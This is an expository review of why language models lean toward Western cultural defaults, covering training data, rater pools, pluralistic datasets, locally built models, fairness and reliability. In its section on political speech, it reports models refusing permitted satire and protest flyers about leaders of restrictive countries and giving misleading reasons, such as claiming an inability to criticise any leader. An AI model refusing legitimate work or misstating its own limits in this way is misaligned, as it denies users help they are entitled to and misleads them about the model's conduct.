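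Even a clear change in decisions would not show whether the advice had harmed anyone. To find out, the researchers would have to ask both the participants and the relatives how things turned out, and decide in advance what to conclude if their answers differed.

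## Training: where the defaults come from and attempts to change them

If such a trial found that Western defaults harm people, developers would need to know whether to change the text a model first learns from, the ratings that reward some answers over others, or the principles they write for the model's behaviour. Outsiders can rarely change one of these while holding the others fixed, so most evidence about what causes the defaults comes from comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

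### The languages in the training text

Few developers publish the text they train on, so researchers often use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as a stand-in. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, list the shares of 24 languages in the October 2025 crawl, including these:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl |
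|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% |
| German | 134 | 6.0% |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.2% |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% |
| Bengali | 284 | 0.11% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003% |

Per speaker, the archive holds about 140 times as much German as Hindi. In an August 2026 crawl, 122 languages each had less than 0.1% of the pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. (The 1.7 billion is shaky, because Keenable had speaker numbers for only seven of those languages.)

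The archive also seems to miss much of what people write. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at about 20% of all web pages and Hindi at 3.8%. Some of OBDILCI's figures are estimates, but if these are roughly right, Hindi's share of Common Crawl is about a twentieth of its share of the web. Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites for it to visit, and *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) reports continuing work on neglected languages.

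The language of a text is an unreliable guide to the culture it reflects, so English web text alone may not explain the models' Western lean. An Indian newspaper column about caring for parents may well be in English, and a Hindi website may carry translated American career advice.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also tested what models do in languages with little text. With the help of GPT-5.1, they wrote 1,320 short questions about culture, from manners to commodity markets, and translated them into 23 other languages, for a total of 31,680. One question asks what values shape family life "in region/place" and tells the model to choose the place. Eight models answered, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, and another model identified the countries in each answer.

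About two-thirds of the answers concerned a country where the language of the question is official. Apart from these, the models mentioned Japan and the United States most. Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini. Even in English, the 10,560 answers mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

The less text a language had in Common Crawl, the fewer different countries the models named (the rank correlation was 0.84). With less text, the answers narrowed mostly to the speakers' own country and did not become more American. In Assamese, 83% of the answers were about India, while in English only 31% were about any country where English is official.

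The study counts how often models mention each country and does not measure the values they express. A model can choose Assam and still describe its families as a foreign guidebook would, and the many mentions of Japan do not mean that models give advice reflecting Japanese values.

### Before and after post-training

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the stages of training. The study covered nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Some had only been pretrained on text, while others had also gone through one or both of the usual post-training steps: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference tuning, in which it learns from comparisons between answers.

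The study used 245 opinion-survey questions with answers from seven countries. For each question, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more Llama 2 agreed with Americans than with people in three other countries. A negative number means it agreed with Americans less.

| Compared with | Before post-training | After post-training |
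|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models changed in similar ways. Before post-training, all of them agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards they agreed more with Americans. The comparisons with Germany and Australia showed no significant change.

Before post-training, the models had already been trained on the English text but showed little Western lean, which is evidence against the view that the text alone produces it. The shifts are small, though, and survey answers from a model without post-training are hard to interpret. Such a model may spread its probability almost at random over the answers, which would make it look about equally close to everyone. In that case, post-training would reveal a lean the model had already learned from the text.

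Ryan and colleagues also looked at the languages in the fine-tuning data. About 13% of the examples for one model, Tülu 2, were not in English, mostly by accident, while those for another, Zephyr, were 99.9% English. The non-English examples apparently helped Tülu 2 read and answer questions in most of the nine languages tested, but both models still moved towards American opinion. Adding languages to the examples can evidently improve a model's skills without changing whose opinions its answers resemble.

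Post-training also widened a gap in how well models understood different speakers of English. In one test, a model had to guess the secret word from the transcript of a word-guessing game. Before post-training, Mistral was right about 8% of the time, with little difference between dialects. After supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. A model that misses part of what Indian users write may give them worse advice, whatever values the advice reflects.

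Fernandez de Landa and colleagues more recently compared eight open models with and without post-training, using their English questions. They conclude that post-training pushes models towards both Japan and the United States. Their counts support this for Japan, whose mentions rose in every model, from an average of 148 to 341.

Post-training did not shift the models uniformly towards the West. The average number of mentions of the United States rose only from 299 to 343, and it fell in four of the eight models. The models left an average of 243 questions without a usable answer before post-training and 13 afterwards, and mentions of the United States per answered question did not rise. Three of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and these mentioned China much more often after post-training (from 32 times to 310 in the smallest).

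The most detailed evidence comes from OLMo, a family of open models whose developer also releases versions from the middle of post-training.

| Model | Country mentioned | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
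| OLMo 3 7B | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |

Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, but the countries favoured differed between models. In the smaller OLMo 2, mentions of the United States rose more than fivefold, while in OLMo 3 they barely changed and mentions of Japan rose elevenfold. Something in the example answers used for fine-tuning probably accounts for this, but the researchers did not examine them.

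Post-training does not always shift models' values in the same direction. In the PACT benchmark, it made Llama more willing to put personal preferences before local norms and Mistral less willing. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), drawing on earlier work, suggests a "cultural data funnel", in which each later stage of training uses data with less explicit cultural content, from fewer places. This might explain why post-training narrows a model's answers, but not why those answers lean Western.

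### Who rates the answers

In preference tuning, raters compare two or more answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If most of the raters are American, they might reward advice that reflects American norms without noticing.

The older rating datasets were narrow. A table in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used set of 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from only 115 people. Hiring raters in more countries may not fix this. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarises an opinion piece claiming that companies do employ raters from many countries but train them to apply standardised Western criteria. If so, raters in Nairobi and Ohio may give the same scores because they follow the same instructions. The summary offers no evidence for the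 claim, which could be checked against the companies' rating instructions.

The rater is often another language model. Ryan and colleagues studied four chat models closely, and for three of them the ratings came from GPT-4. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4 may therefore have influenced models that OpenAI did not build. This could be one reason models from different companies lean the same way, although the study did not test it.

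Training with a biased rater does not necessarily produce a biased model. Starling, one of the four, was trained with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters would prefer. Ryan and colleagues gave the reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in 181 countries as answers. Its ranking of the countries closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). But the finished Starling model did not adopt this ranking, and its own stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral.

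Ryan and colleagues think the preference had no effect because such questions rarely came up in training. By the same logic, raters' views on duty to parents would shape a model's advice mainly if they had rated answers to questions about parents, so we can infer little from the raters' nationalities alone.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found a further problem: raters can only choose from the answers they see. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the answers on the screen are secular, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and the dataset records a preference the rater does not have.

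To see how often this might happen, the researchers had YouGov survey 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose between four replies to each. For most requests, the researchers hand-picked three of the replies, one from each end of an axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map and a balanced one in between. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer. In every country, including the United States, people's choices spread widely to both sides of the middle.

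The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expression side, which included only 41% of the people. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Drawing several answers from a model does not help much. If each answer has a chance p of expressing traditional values, the chance that at least one of four does so is:

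chance = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

With p at 4%, this comes to 15%, the average that Zhang and colleagues found. A rater who wanted a traditional answer would find none in 85% of cases. The models could write such answers when asked, but by default they rarely did. This scarcity also perpetuates the lean, because each new model learns from choices between answers that earlier models produced.

### Written principles

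OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which set out how each company wants its models to behave. Both companies ask their models to respect people's right to make their own choices and to be useful to people with differing values. This respect for choice might cause the individualism seen in the results on marriage advice.

That conclusion is an inference. A model that follows a principle of respecting the eldest child's choice should help a child who wants to stay as readily as one who wants to leave. The principle could still tilt the advice less obviously, by leading the model to treat the decision as the child's alone. In many families the parents, an uncle and the siblings would all expect a say, so telling the child "it's your decision" already takes a side on who should decide.

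A developer could test the principle's effect by training two copies of a model, identical except for the principle, and giving both the same family dilemmas. Without such an experiment, the evidence is circumstantial and somewhat mixed. Models from Chinese and European developers also lean towards self-expression in value surveys, and DeepSeek's answers have been closer to American ones than to Chinese ones. This is evidence against any one company's document being the main cause. The documents could still contribute, because some developers train on answers or ratings from other companies' models.

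OpenAI sought public input on its principles in 2025, under the name "collective alignment". Public input can make the text of a principle more widely acceptable. Finding out whether it also changes the advice would require comparing the model's answers before and after the change to the principle.

### What a better model would do

Anyone who wants to change a default has to decide what should replace it. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) summarises three aims that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. Suppose again that 60% of eldest children in some country would stay with their parents and 40% would take the job abroad.

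- **Show the range of reasonable answers.** The model tells the child that some people would stay, some would go and pay for care, and some would look for a better job nearer home, and gives the reasons for each.
- **Follow a stated perspective.** The child asks what someone who puts family first would do, and the model answers from that point of view. If the child asks for the opposite view, the model gives that just as well.
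- **Match a population.** If many such children ask, the model recommends staying 60% of the time and going 40% of the time.

Matching a population makes sense when a researcher wants a model to stand in for survey respondents. It is an odd way to give advice, because what a particular child hears would depend on chance. Following a stated perspective avoids this, but users who don't state one still get the default. Showing the range of reasonable answers seems to suit the eldest child best, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. People disagree about that too, for example about whether to include the view that only a son may leave.

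### Ratings from five countries

To give raters a wider range of answers to choose from, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn more from deliberately varied sets of answers. They took questions from PRISM, an earlier dataset of ratings from an unusually varied group of people, and had GPT-4o pick the answers that best fitted a given value, such as traditionalism. Training on ordinary sets of answers hardly changed the models, even when 21 different models had written the answers. After training on the deliberately varied sets, the models' answers fitted the target value better than the original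 models' answers in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a value from varied data, but not that anyone preferred the resulting models. The researchers say they don't recommend models that serve only one of these values.

The Community Alignment dataset, collected with the same method, contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons were not in English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 questions, so researchers can see where raters disagree. This is impossible with most rating datasets, which have one rater per question. Only two of the five countries, Brazil and India, are outside North America and Europe, so a model trained on these ratings would learn nothing directly from people in Africa or the Arab world.

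### Training on survey answers

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to use value surveys because these cover far more countries than any rating project. Even PRISM, which had participants from 75 countries, drew more than 40% of them from the United States and Britain. Survey answers are too short to train a chatbot on, so the team had language models turn them into conversations.

The PLURAL dataset has about 500,000 examples based on the survey answers of 2,000 real respondents in 20 countries. It uses only questions about what people ought to do, leaving out those about habits or facts. Each example starts with one respondent, for instance a woman in Brazil, and her answers to a group of related questions about family, work and leisure. A model writes a realistic request that raises a conflict covered by those questions, an answer that fits what she told the interviewer, and a contrasting answer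 that does not. A second step expands both answers into the usual style of an assistant.

The researchers trained a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested each version on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward the best performers. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on the nine cultural dimensions of GLOBE, the study behind CCD-Bench. If m is the model's average score on a dimension and c is the country's, the error is:

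error = (|m₁ − c₁| + |m₂ − c₂| + … + |m₉ − c₉|) / 9

Training reduced the error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model which country the user was from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not significant. The survey answers seem to matter, because training on Indian data built in the same way from invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same amount of data from real respondents. Training on Community Alignment helped moderately for India but not for Brazil.

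People also noticed the difference. In a blind comparison, participants from the country concerned chose which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held there. They picked the trained model's answer over the original's with a probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so users would notice less of a difference on ordinary questions. Participants also judged how typical the answers were, not how helpful, and a person can find an answer typical of her country without wanting it as advice.

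A more serious doubt is whether the models learned the differences between countries. The five trained versions stayed very similar to one another and kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries' profiles. Training on the preferred answers alone, without the contrasting ones, kept 30%. Much of the improvement may therefore be a shift away from Llama's default that all five versions share. One way to check would be to see whether the version trained on Indians fits India any better than the version trained on Zimbabweans does.

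Scores for gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier safety training may have limited the change, since matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. PLURAL includes such views when respondents held them, along with the view that bribery is justifiable, so a developer who used the whole dataset would be training a model to argue for these views.

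The source of the training data also determines whose version of a culture a model learns. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (Yoo, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turned South Korea's national social studies curriculum into questions and answers for fine-tuning. A curriculum is convenient because it is already organised and covers many topics. But it contains what a state wants pupils to learn, which may differ a good deal from what their parents would tell an interviewer.

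### Models built for one country

Governments and companies in several countries have sponsored their own models, partly hoping they will fit local values better. Dhruv Agarwal, who led the work on PLURAL and the earlier experiment on writing suggestions, tested this in India with Sitaram and other colleagues. Their 2025 paper, *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for Indian users, such as Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, with six global ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

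On the Inglehart–Welzel map, no model fell in the same quarter as India. With ordinary English prompts, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models were. Sarvam-M was the closest of the Indian models, but Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built on, was closer to India than Sarvam-M was.

The researchers also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. They measured a model's tilt as a fraction of the largest tilt possible on each question:

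tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity of India to US)

The tilt runs from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). In an invented example, if the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.50, and a model's similarity is 0.60 to India and 0.71 to the United States, the tilt is −0.11 / 0.50 = −0.22. Sarvam-M's average tilt was also −0.22, which is further towards the United States than Mistral's. None of the Indian models had a significant tilt towards India when asked in English without further cues. When asked in Hindi, two of them had a significant but small tilt towards India.

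One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30% answered "very good" and 17% "very bad", while 63% of Americans answered "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Many people will think this is the right answer. It is also far more one-sided than American opinion, so calling the model American is only roughly accurate. Its answers are closer to the American average than to the Indian one, but they lack the disagreement found in either country.

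Training on Indian languages did not reliably add knowledge of India either. On 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs, Sarvam-M got 79% right, while Mistral, the model it was built from, got 81%. Of three other Indian models compared with their base models, two did worse and one did slightly better. In a writing experiment with 115 Indians, Sarvam-M's suggestions Westernised or exoticised people's essays, much as GPT-4o's did.

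Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of Indian material, especially in the first stage of training. This is plausible, since several of the Indian models are global models with some extra training. Their study did not include a model trained from the start on mostly Indian text, so it can't show whether that would work. It also can't settle the question for other regions, because models such as Jais, which is built for Arabic speakers, and those from Southeast Asia have different languages and sources to draw on. Fluency in a language doesn't guarantee an understanding of its speakers' culture. Agarwal and colleagues mention an Arabic model that associated prayer with drinking alcohol.

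A model's answers sometimes reflect its developer's home country. Kan and colleagues found this when they compared Chinese models with Western ones. Gao, Shimizu and colleagues tested five models with Japanese, English and Chinese backgrounds on Japanese workplace norms, and found biases that matched where the models had been trained.

But a local model can also learn local prejudices. *JUBAKU* (2026) tested nine Japanese models on dialogues that Japanese annotators wrote about stereotypes Western tests miss, such as those about regional dialects. The models picked the unbiased reply only 23% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 91% for people. The annotators designed the dialogues to make models fail, so the models would presumably do better in ordinary conversation. The same models scored higher on tests adapted from English, a pattern also seen with caste and gender.

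None of these studies asked a locally built model for advice on a family dilemma and compared its answer with local people's. Sarvam-M and Mistral would make a good pair for such a test because they share origins. A researcher could give both models the eldest child's message in Hindi and in English, then show the replies to Indian readers of different ages without saying which model wrote which. The researcher could then ask the readers whether they would give the same advice to their own son or daughter.

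## Fairness and reliability when one default serves many societies

If Indian readers did prefer a locally built model's advice, this would not yet show that global models treat Indians unfairly. The case for unfairness needs three premises:

1. The default fits some users better than others.
2. Users cannot easily see the default or change it.
3. The worse fit falls on people who had less say in building the model.

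The conclusion is that the service is unfair to those people. The premises are not equally strong.

The value surveys support the first premise on topics such as personal freedom, and newer evidence extends it to written answers. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how well three open models' answers match documented norms in English-speaking and other countries. When the prompt gave no information about the norm, the answers matched English-speaking countries' norms better by 22 to 26 percentage points in free writing, but by at most 11 points when the models chose from a list. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably understate the problem for advice. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), models did poorly on scenarios from African-Islamic and Orthodox European countries.

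A model's default is hard to see, because a single reply doesn't show what a different default would have produced, but it is easier to change. When the prompt in *The Culture Within* stated the relevant value as well as the country, between 41% and 54% of the answers that had contradicted the local norm came to match it, and more than 90% of the answers that already matched still did. This takes only one extra sentence, but the users who need it are mostly outside English-speaking countries, and they have to know that it would help.

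The third premise is the weakest. China has several leading developers, yet DeepSeek's survey answers were closer to American ones than to Chinese ones, so a say in building models does not guarantee a good fit. How well the default serves people also varies within countries. Americans differed widely in Zhang and colleagues' survey, and a devout family in Alabama may find the mostly secular default about as alien as a devout family in Kano does, although the Alabama family can at least vote for the legislators who regulate the developers.

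Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that the service is unfair. Every default fits somebody badly, and a user in Kano may be better off with an ill-fitting adviser than with none. A critic also has to claim that the developer could have served such users better at a reasonable cost, and whether that is true depends on the alternatives.

### The woman who disagrees with her neighbours

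The best reply to the fairness argument is that individuals can differ from their national average. Suppose a woman doesn't want to marry the man her parents have found for her, but everybody she knows thinks she should. A default that puts her choice first fits her well, even though it fits her neighbours badly. A model adjusted to the national majority would favour the views of the people she is trying to resist. She also has very little say in how developers build models or in her own family, so concern for people with little say supports the default here.

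A starker case comes from survey data in Tajikistan, where only 23% of respondents said that it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. GPT-3.5 answered "never". By the usual measures this is a large cultural mismatch, but few people would want a developer to correct it.

The reply has limits. Another woman might like the match and want help judging whether the man is kind, and a model that assumes she needs rescuing would serve her badly. The default helps the first woman only by luck, because the model would have given both women the same advice. The eldest child's question about a job abroad involves no comparable threat to anyone's rights, so the case of the unwanted husband can't justify a self-first default there.

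The Tajik example comes from *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, in which Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested whether less WEIRD models are worse for human rights. They put World Values Survey questions to five models and, for each model, ranked countries by how closely people's answers resembled the model's. They then correlated each ranking with rankings of how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic the countries are. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings match perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

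Three models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, including that of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). An answer counted as a violation if at least two models judged it to be one.

| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Correlation with "democratic" | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, ASEAN declaration |
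|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures are the differences from GPT-4 in percentage points. Compared with GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues call the most WEIRD of the five models, Qwen was worse by 0.1 points and BLOOM by 1.7. Under the ASEAN declaration, GPT-3.5 had the most violations of any model. GPT-4 may have done best simply because it was the most capable model or had the most careful post-training.

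The scoring is also shaky. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were both judges and models under test, although their verdicts agreed with human labels on 91% of 150 sampled answers. Some "violations" are odd. For example, the judges marked down GPT-4 and BLOOM for answering that elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates, which describes an abuse without approving of it.

GPT-3.5 and BLOOM were at opposite ends of the WEIRD ranking, but both agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time. A Western lean evidently did not prevent a model from endorsing that view, and these figures give developers little reason to fear that a better cultural fit must come at the expense of human rights.

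### Restrictions that travel

Adapting a model to a country can mean adapting it to that country's censors. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies in March 2026 to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. It sent every request in English from Australia.

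The models refused 14% of the requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. They refused 34% of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% for the freer group and 59% for the restrictive group, while GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none.

The models' explanations for refusing were often misleading. Claude declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once adding that it could not criticise "any other political leader". It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which does not bind a user in Australia. Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, argues on the Board's behalf that such models end up restricting everybody's speech.

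The Oversight Board could not determine the cause of the refusals. Local law does not fully explain them, since Taiwan protects free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Some of the caution may be meant to protect users, because a flyer against the king could put someone in Bangkok in prison and the models could not tell where the user was. But that would mean the models treated users as if they were in the country they asked about. If models did the same with family advice, a Saudi student in Brisbane who asked about a quarrel with her father might get an answer suited to Riyadh.

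The result also suggests that models do not only export Western values. On this topic, models built mostly by American companies applied other governments' restrictions in a free country.

### A hundred users and three policies

Suppose 100 people in one country ask the eldest child's question without revealing their values, and 70 want family-first advice while 30 want self-first advice. In a second country, the numbers are reversed.

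A developer could use a self-first default everywhere, follow the majority in each country, or have the model ask users what matters to them before it advises. If everyone answered, everyone would get the kind of advice that suits them. Suppose instead that 20 people in each country ignore the question and get the advice that suits the national majority. If they are typical of their country, 6 of the 20 (30%) get advice that doesn't suit them.

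| Policy | Misfitted, first country | Misfitted, second country | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-first everywhere | 70 | 30 | None |
| National majority | 30 | 30 | The model must know the country |
| Ask first | 6 | 6 | 200 extra questions |

The self-first default gives the wrong advice to more than twice as many people in one country as in the other, which is the inequality that the fairness argument is about. Giving each country its own default removes this inequality and reduces the total number of people who get the wrong advice from 100 to 60. But the 30 people in each country who still get the wrong advice are the ones who already disagree with their neighbours.

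Counting heads also assumes that all misfits are equally bad. Let w be how many times worse it is for a self-first person to get family-first advice than the other way round. In the first country, the self-first default then costs 70 and the majority default costs 30w, so following the majority is better only if:

30w < 70, or w < 2.3

For the job abroad, w might be close to 1. For an unwanted marriage, it could easily exceed 2.3, because a wedding is harder to undo than a refusal. A developer might therefore reasonably follow the majority on the job but not on the marriage.

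Asking has its own price. If each question costs the user an annoyance of c, asking is better than following the majority in the first country when:

100c + 6w < 30w, or c < 0.24w

When w is 1, asking is worthwhile as long as being asked is less than about a quarter as bad as getting the wrong advice. That condition seems easy to meet for a life decision, but not for deciding what to bring to a dinner. The harder problem is that people may not know the answer. The eldest child might have come to the model because they can't decide whether family or career matters more. Factual questions would then help more, such as who else could care for the parents and whether the employer would wait a year. A model that scores job applications usually can't ask the applicant anything.

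### When the advice is unreliable for everyone

A model could fit every society equally well and still be unreliable, because the same question can get different answers in different languages, as the experiments on language found. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. A difference like this might be sensible adaptation in advice about a mother-in-law, but it can be a mistake when the question is about law.

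Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this with 60 short prompts that named no country, on matters such as unemployment insurance. Seven American and Chinese models answered each prompt in English and in Chinese. Without further instructions, many answers compared countries or stayed general. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of their English answers and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their Chinese answers. Under the same instruction, even the Chinese developers' models assumed American rules in 81% of their English answers.

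A user writing in Chinese from Toronto could get the rules of a country they left years ago. Wang and Suresh point out that users usually have to notice this error themselves, and that newcomers who know least about local institutions are the least able to do so. They recommend that models ask for the user's location or state at the start which country an answer covers, but they acknowledge that frequent questions also burden users. Their prompts were bare phrases, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", whereas real users often reveal more about their situation.

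Social decisions depend on law more than they seem to. Whether a wife should leave her husband depends partly on who would get the children and the house, and sometimes on whether her visa is tied to the marriage. Advice to "put yourself first" that omits these points is poor advice in any culture. A model's advice can also be right about the law but leave out the consequences, for instance that relatives who pay the younger siblings' school fees will stop if the eldest child leaves.

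The other threat to reliability is scale, because a popular model can give the same bad advice to millions of people. Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and it often doesn't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a set of answers from 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have given 33%. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors in forecasts are also similar, with those of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlating at between 0.74 and 0.82 across 568 questions.

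Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, the share of applicants whom every firm rejects would be:

0.75²⁰ = 0.003, or 0.3%

When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got no interview anywhere. If the models all ranked applicants lower for taking career breaks to care for family, an applicant who had once stayed home with ageing parents could be rejected by all 20 firms for that reason.

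However, 0.3% is a misleading baseline. All the firms had the same job description, so 20 human recruiters would also have agreed about many of the weakest applicants. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected, and on which models and questions one includes. To show that models exclude people unfairly, a researcher would have to compare the models' decisions with those of human recruiters who read the same applications.

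It is less clear that models share errors about personal dilemmas. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts, while *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a study in which models often disagreed about everyday dilemmas. Both findings could be right, since models can write in the same style and raise the same considerations but reach different verdicts. A user who gets opposite verdicts from two models at least learns that the question is open, but matching verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem because the models may share an error.

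### Whose values should the default follow?

Universalists hold that some standards should apply everywhere, whatever local people prefer. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a "floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for cultural differences only above it. Their best argument is that a model cannot be neutral about some practices. They cite UNICEF's finding that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model's advice must either endorse hitting children or overrule those adults' views. They write that a system that encodes every group's prejudices "gives bias a menu". The caste tests, in which models rated Dalits as less suitable matches, show how a model can reproduce such prejudices.

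Kazeev and Phan are universalists, but they do not defend the Western default. They count individualism and collectivism among the legitimate differences above the floor, and call career guidance that wrongly assumes an individualist user "incompetent, not principled". They therefore agree with the critics on the eldest child's question.

Others object that the floor itself is a Western product. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part can be tested against something other than popularity. For example, facts can refute a claim, and outcomes can show that a plan failed. A bigger difficulty is that the floor does not mention equality. Kazeev and Phan count more than 130 jurisdictions where hitting children at home is lawful, so they have to rely on evidence that it harms children. It is harder to say which part of the floor would stop a model from helping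 a family to screen out Dalit suitors, since the family need not lie or break any law.

Pluralists start from the fact that people disagree about what a good answer is. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that the standard for judging a model itself depends on culture, and suggests testing whether a model can explain the range of views within and between societies. Sorensen and colleagues' idea of presenting the whole range of reasonable answers is also pluralist. Its main advantage is that the model doesn't have to guess which side of a local argument the user is on. This matters because people disagree most about the norms of their own culture, as Borah and colleagues found. The woman with the unwanted suitor would learn that some families like hers accept a refusal, and the woman who likes her suitor would not have to defend her choice.

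Presenting several perspectives makes answers longer and vaguer, which may not suit someone who needs to answer an employer by Friday. Pluralists also need limits. Kazeev and Phan point out that Sorensen and colleagues, who are pluralists, exclude unreasonable and hateful answers, so the two camps disagree mainly about how much to exclude and how openly to say so. Neither camp can claim that the law has settled the matter, since Kazeev and Phan read the European Union's AI Act as a law about safety, rights and transparency that does not oblige developers to reproduce what users prefer.

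A third position leaves the choice to the user. According to the Oversight Board, xAI, the company behind Grok, aims to "maximize" user control. The argument for this is strong, because users know their own values better than a developer or a government does, and they have to live with the decision. Letting users choose also avoids stereotyping, because nobody has to infer a person's values from their nationality.

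Even when users can steer a model, those who express no preference still get its default. When the Board asked Grok 4 Fast whether to support the Japanese government, specifying only that the answer be yes or no, the model answered "No". A user's choices also affect other people. If a husband tells the model that wives should obey, his wife has to live with the advice too.

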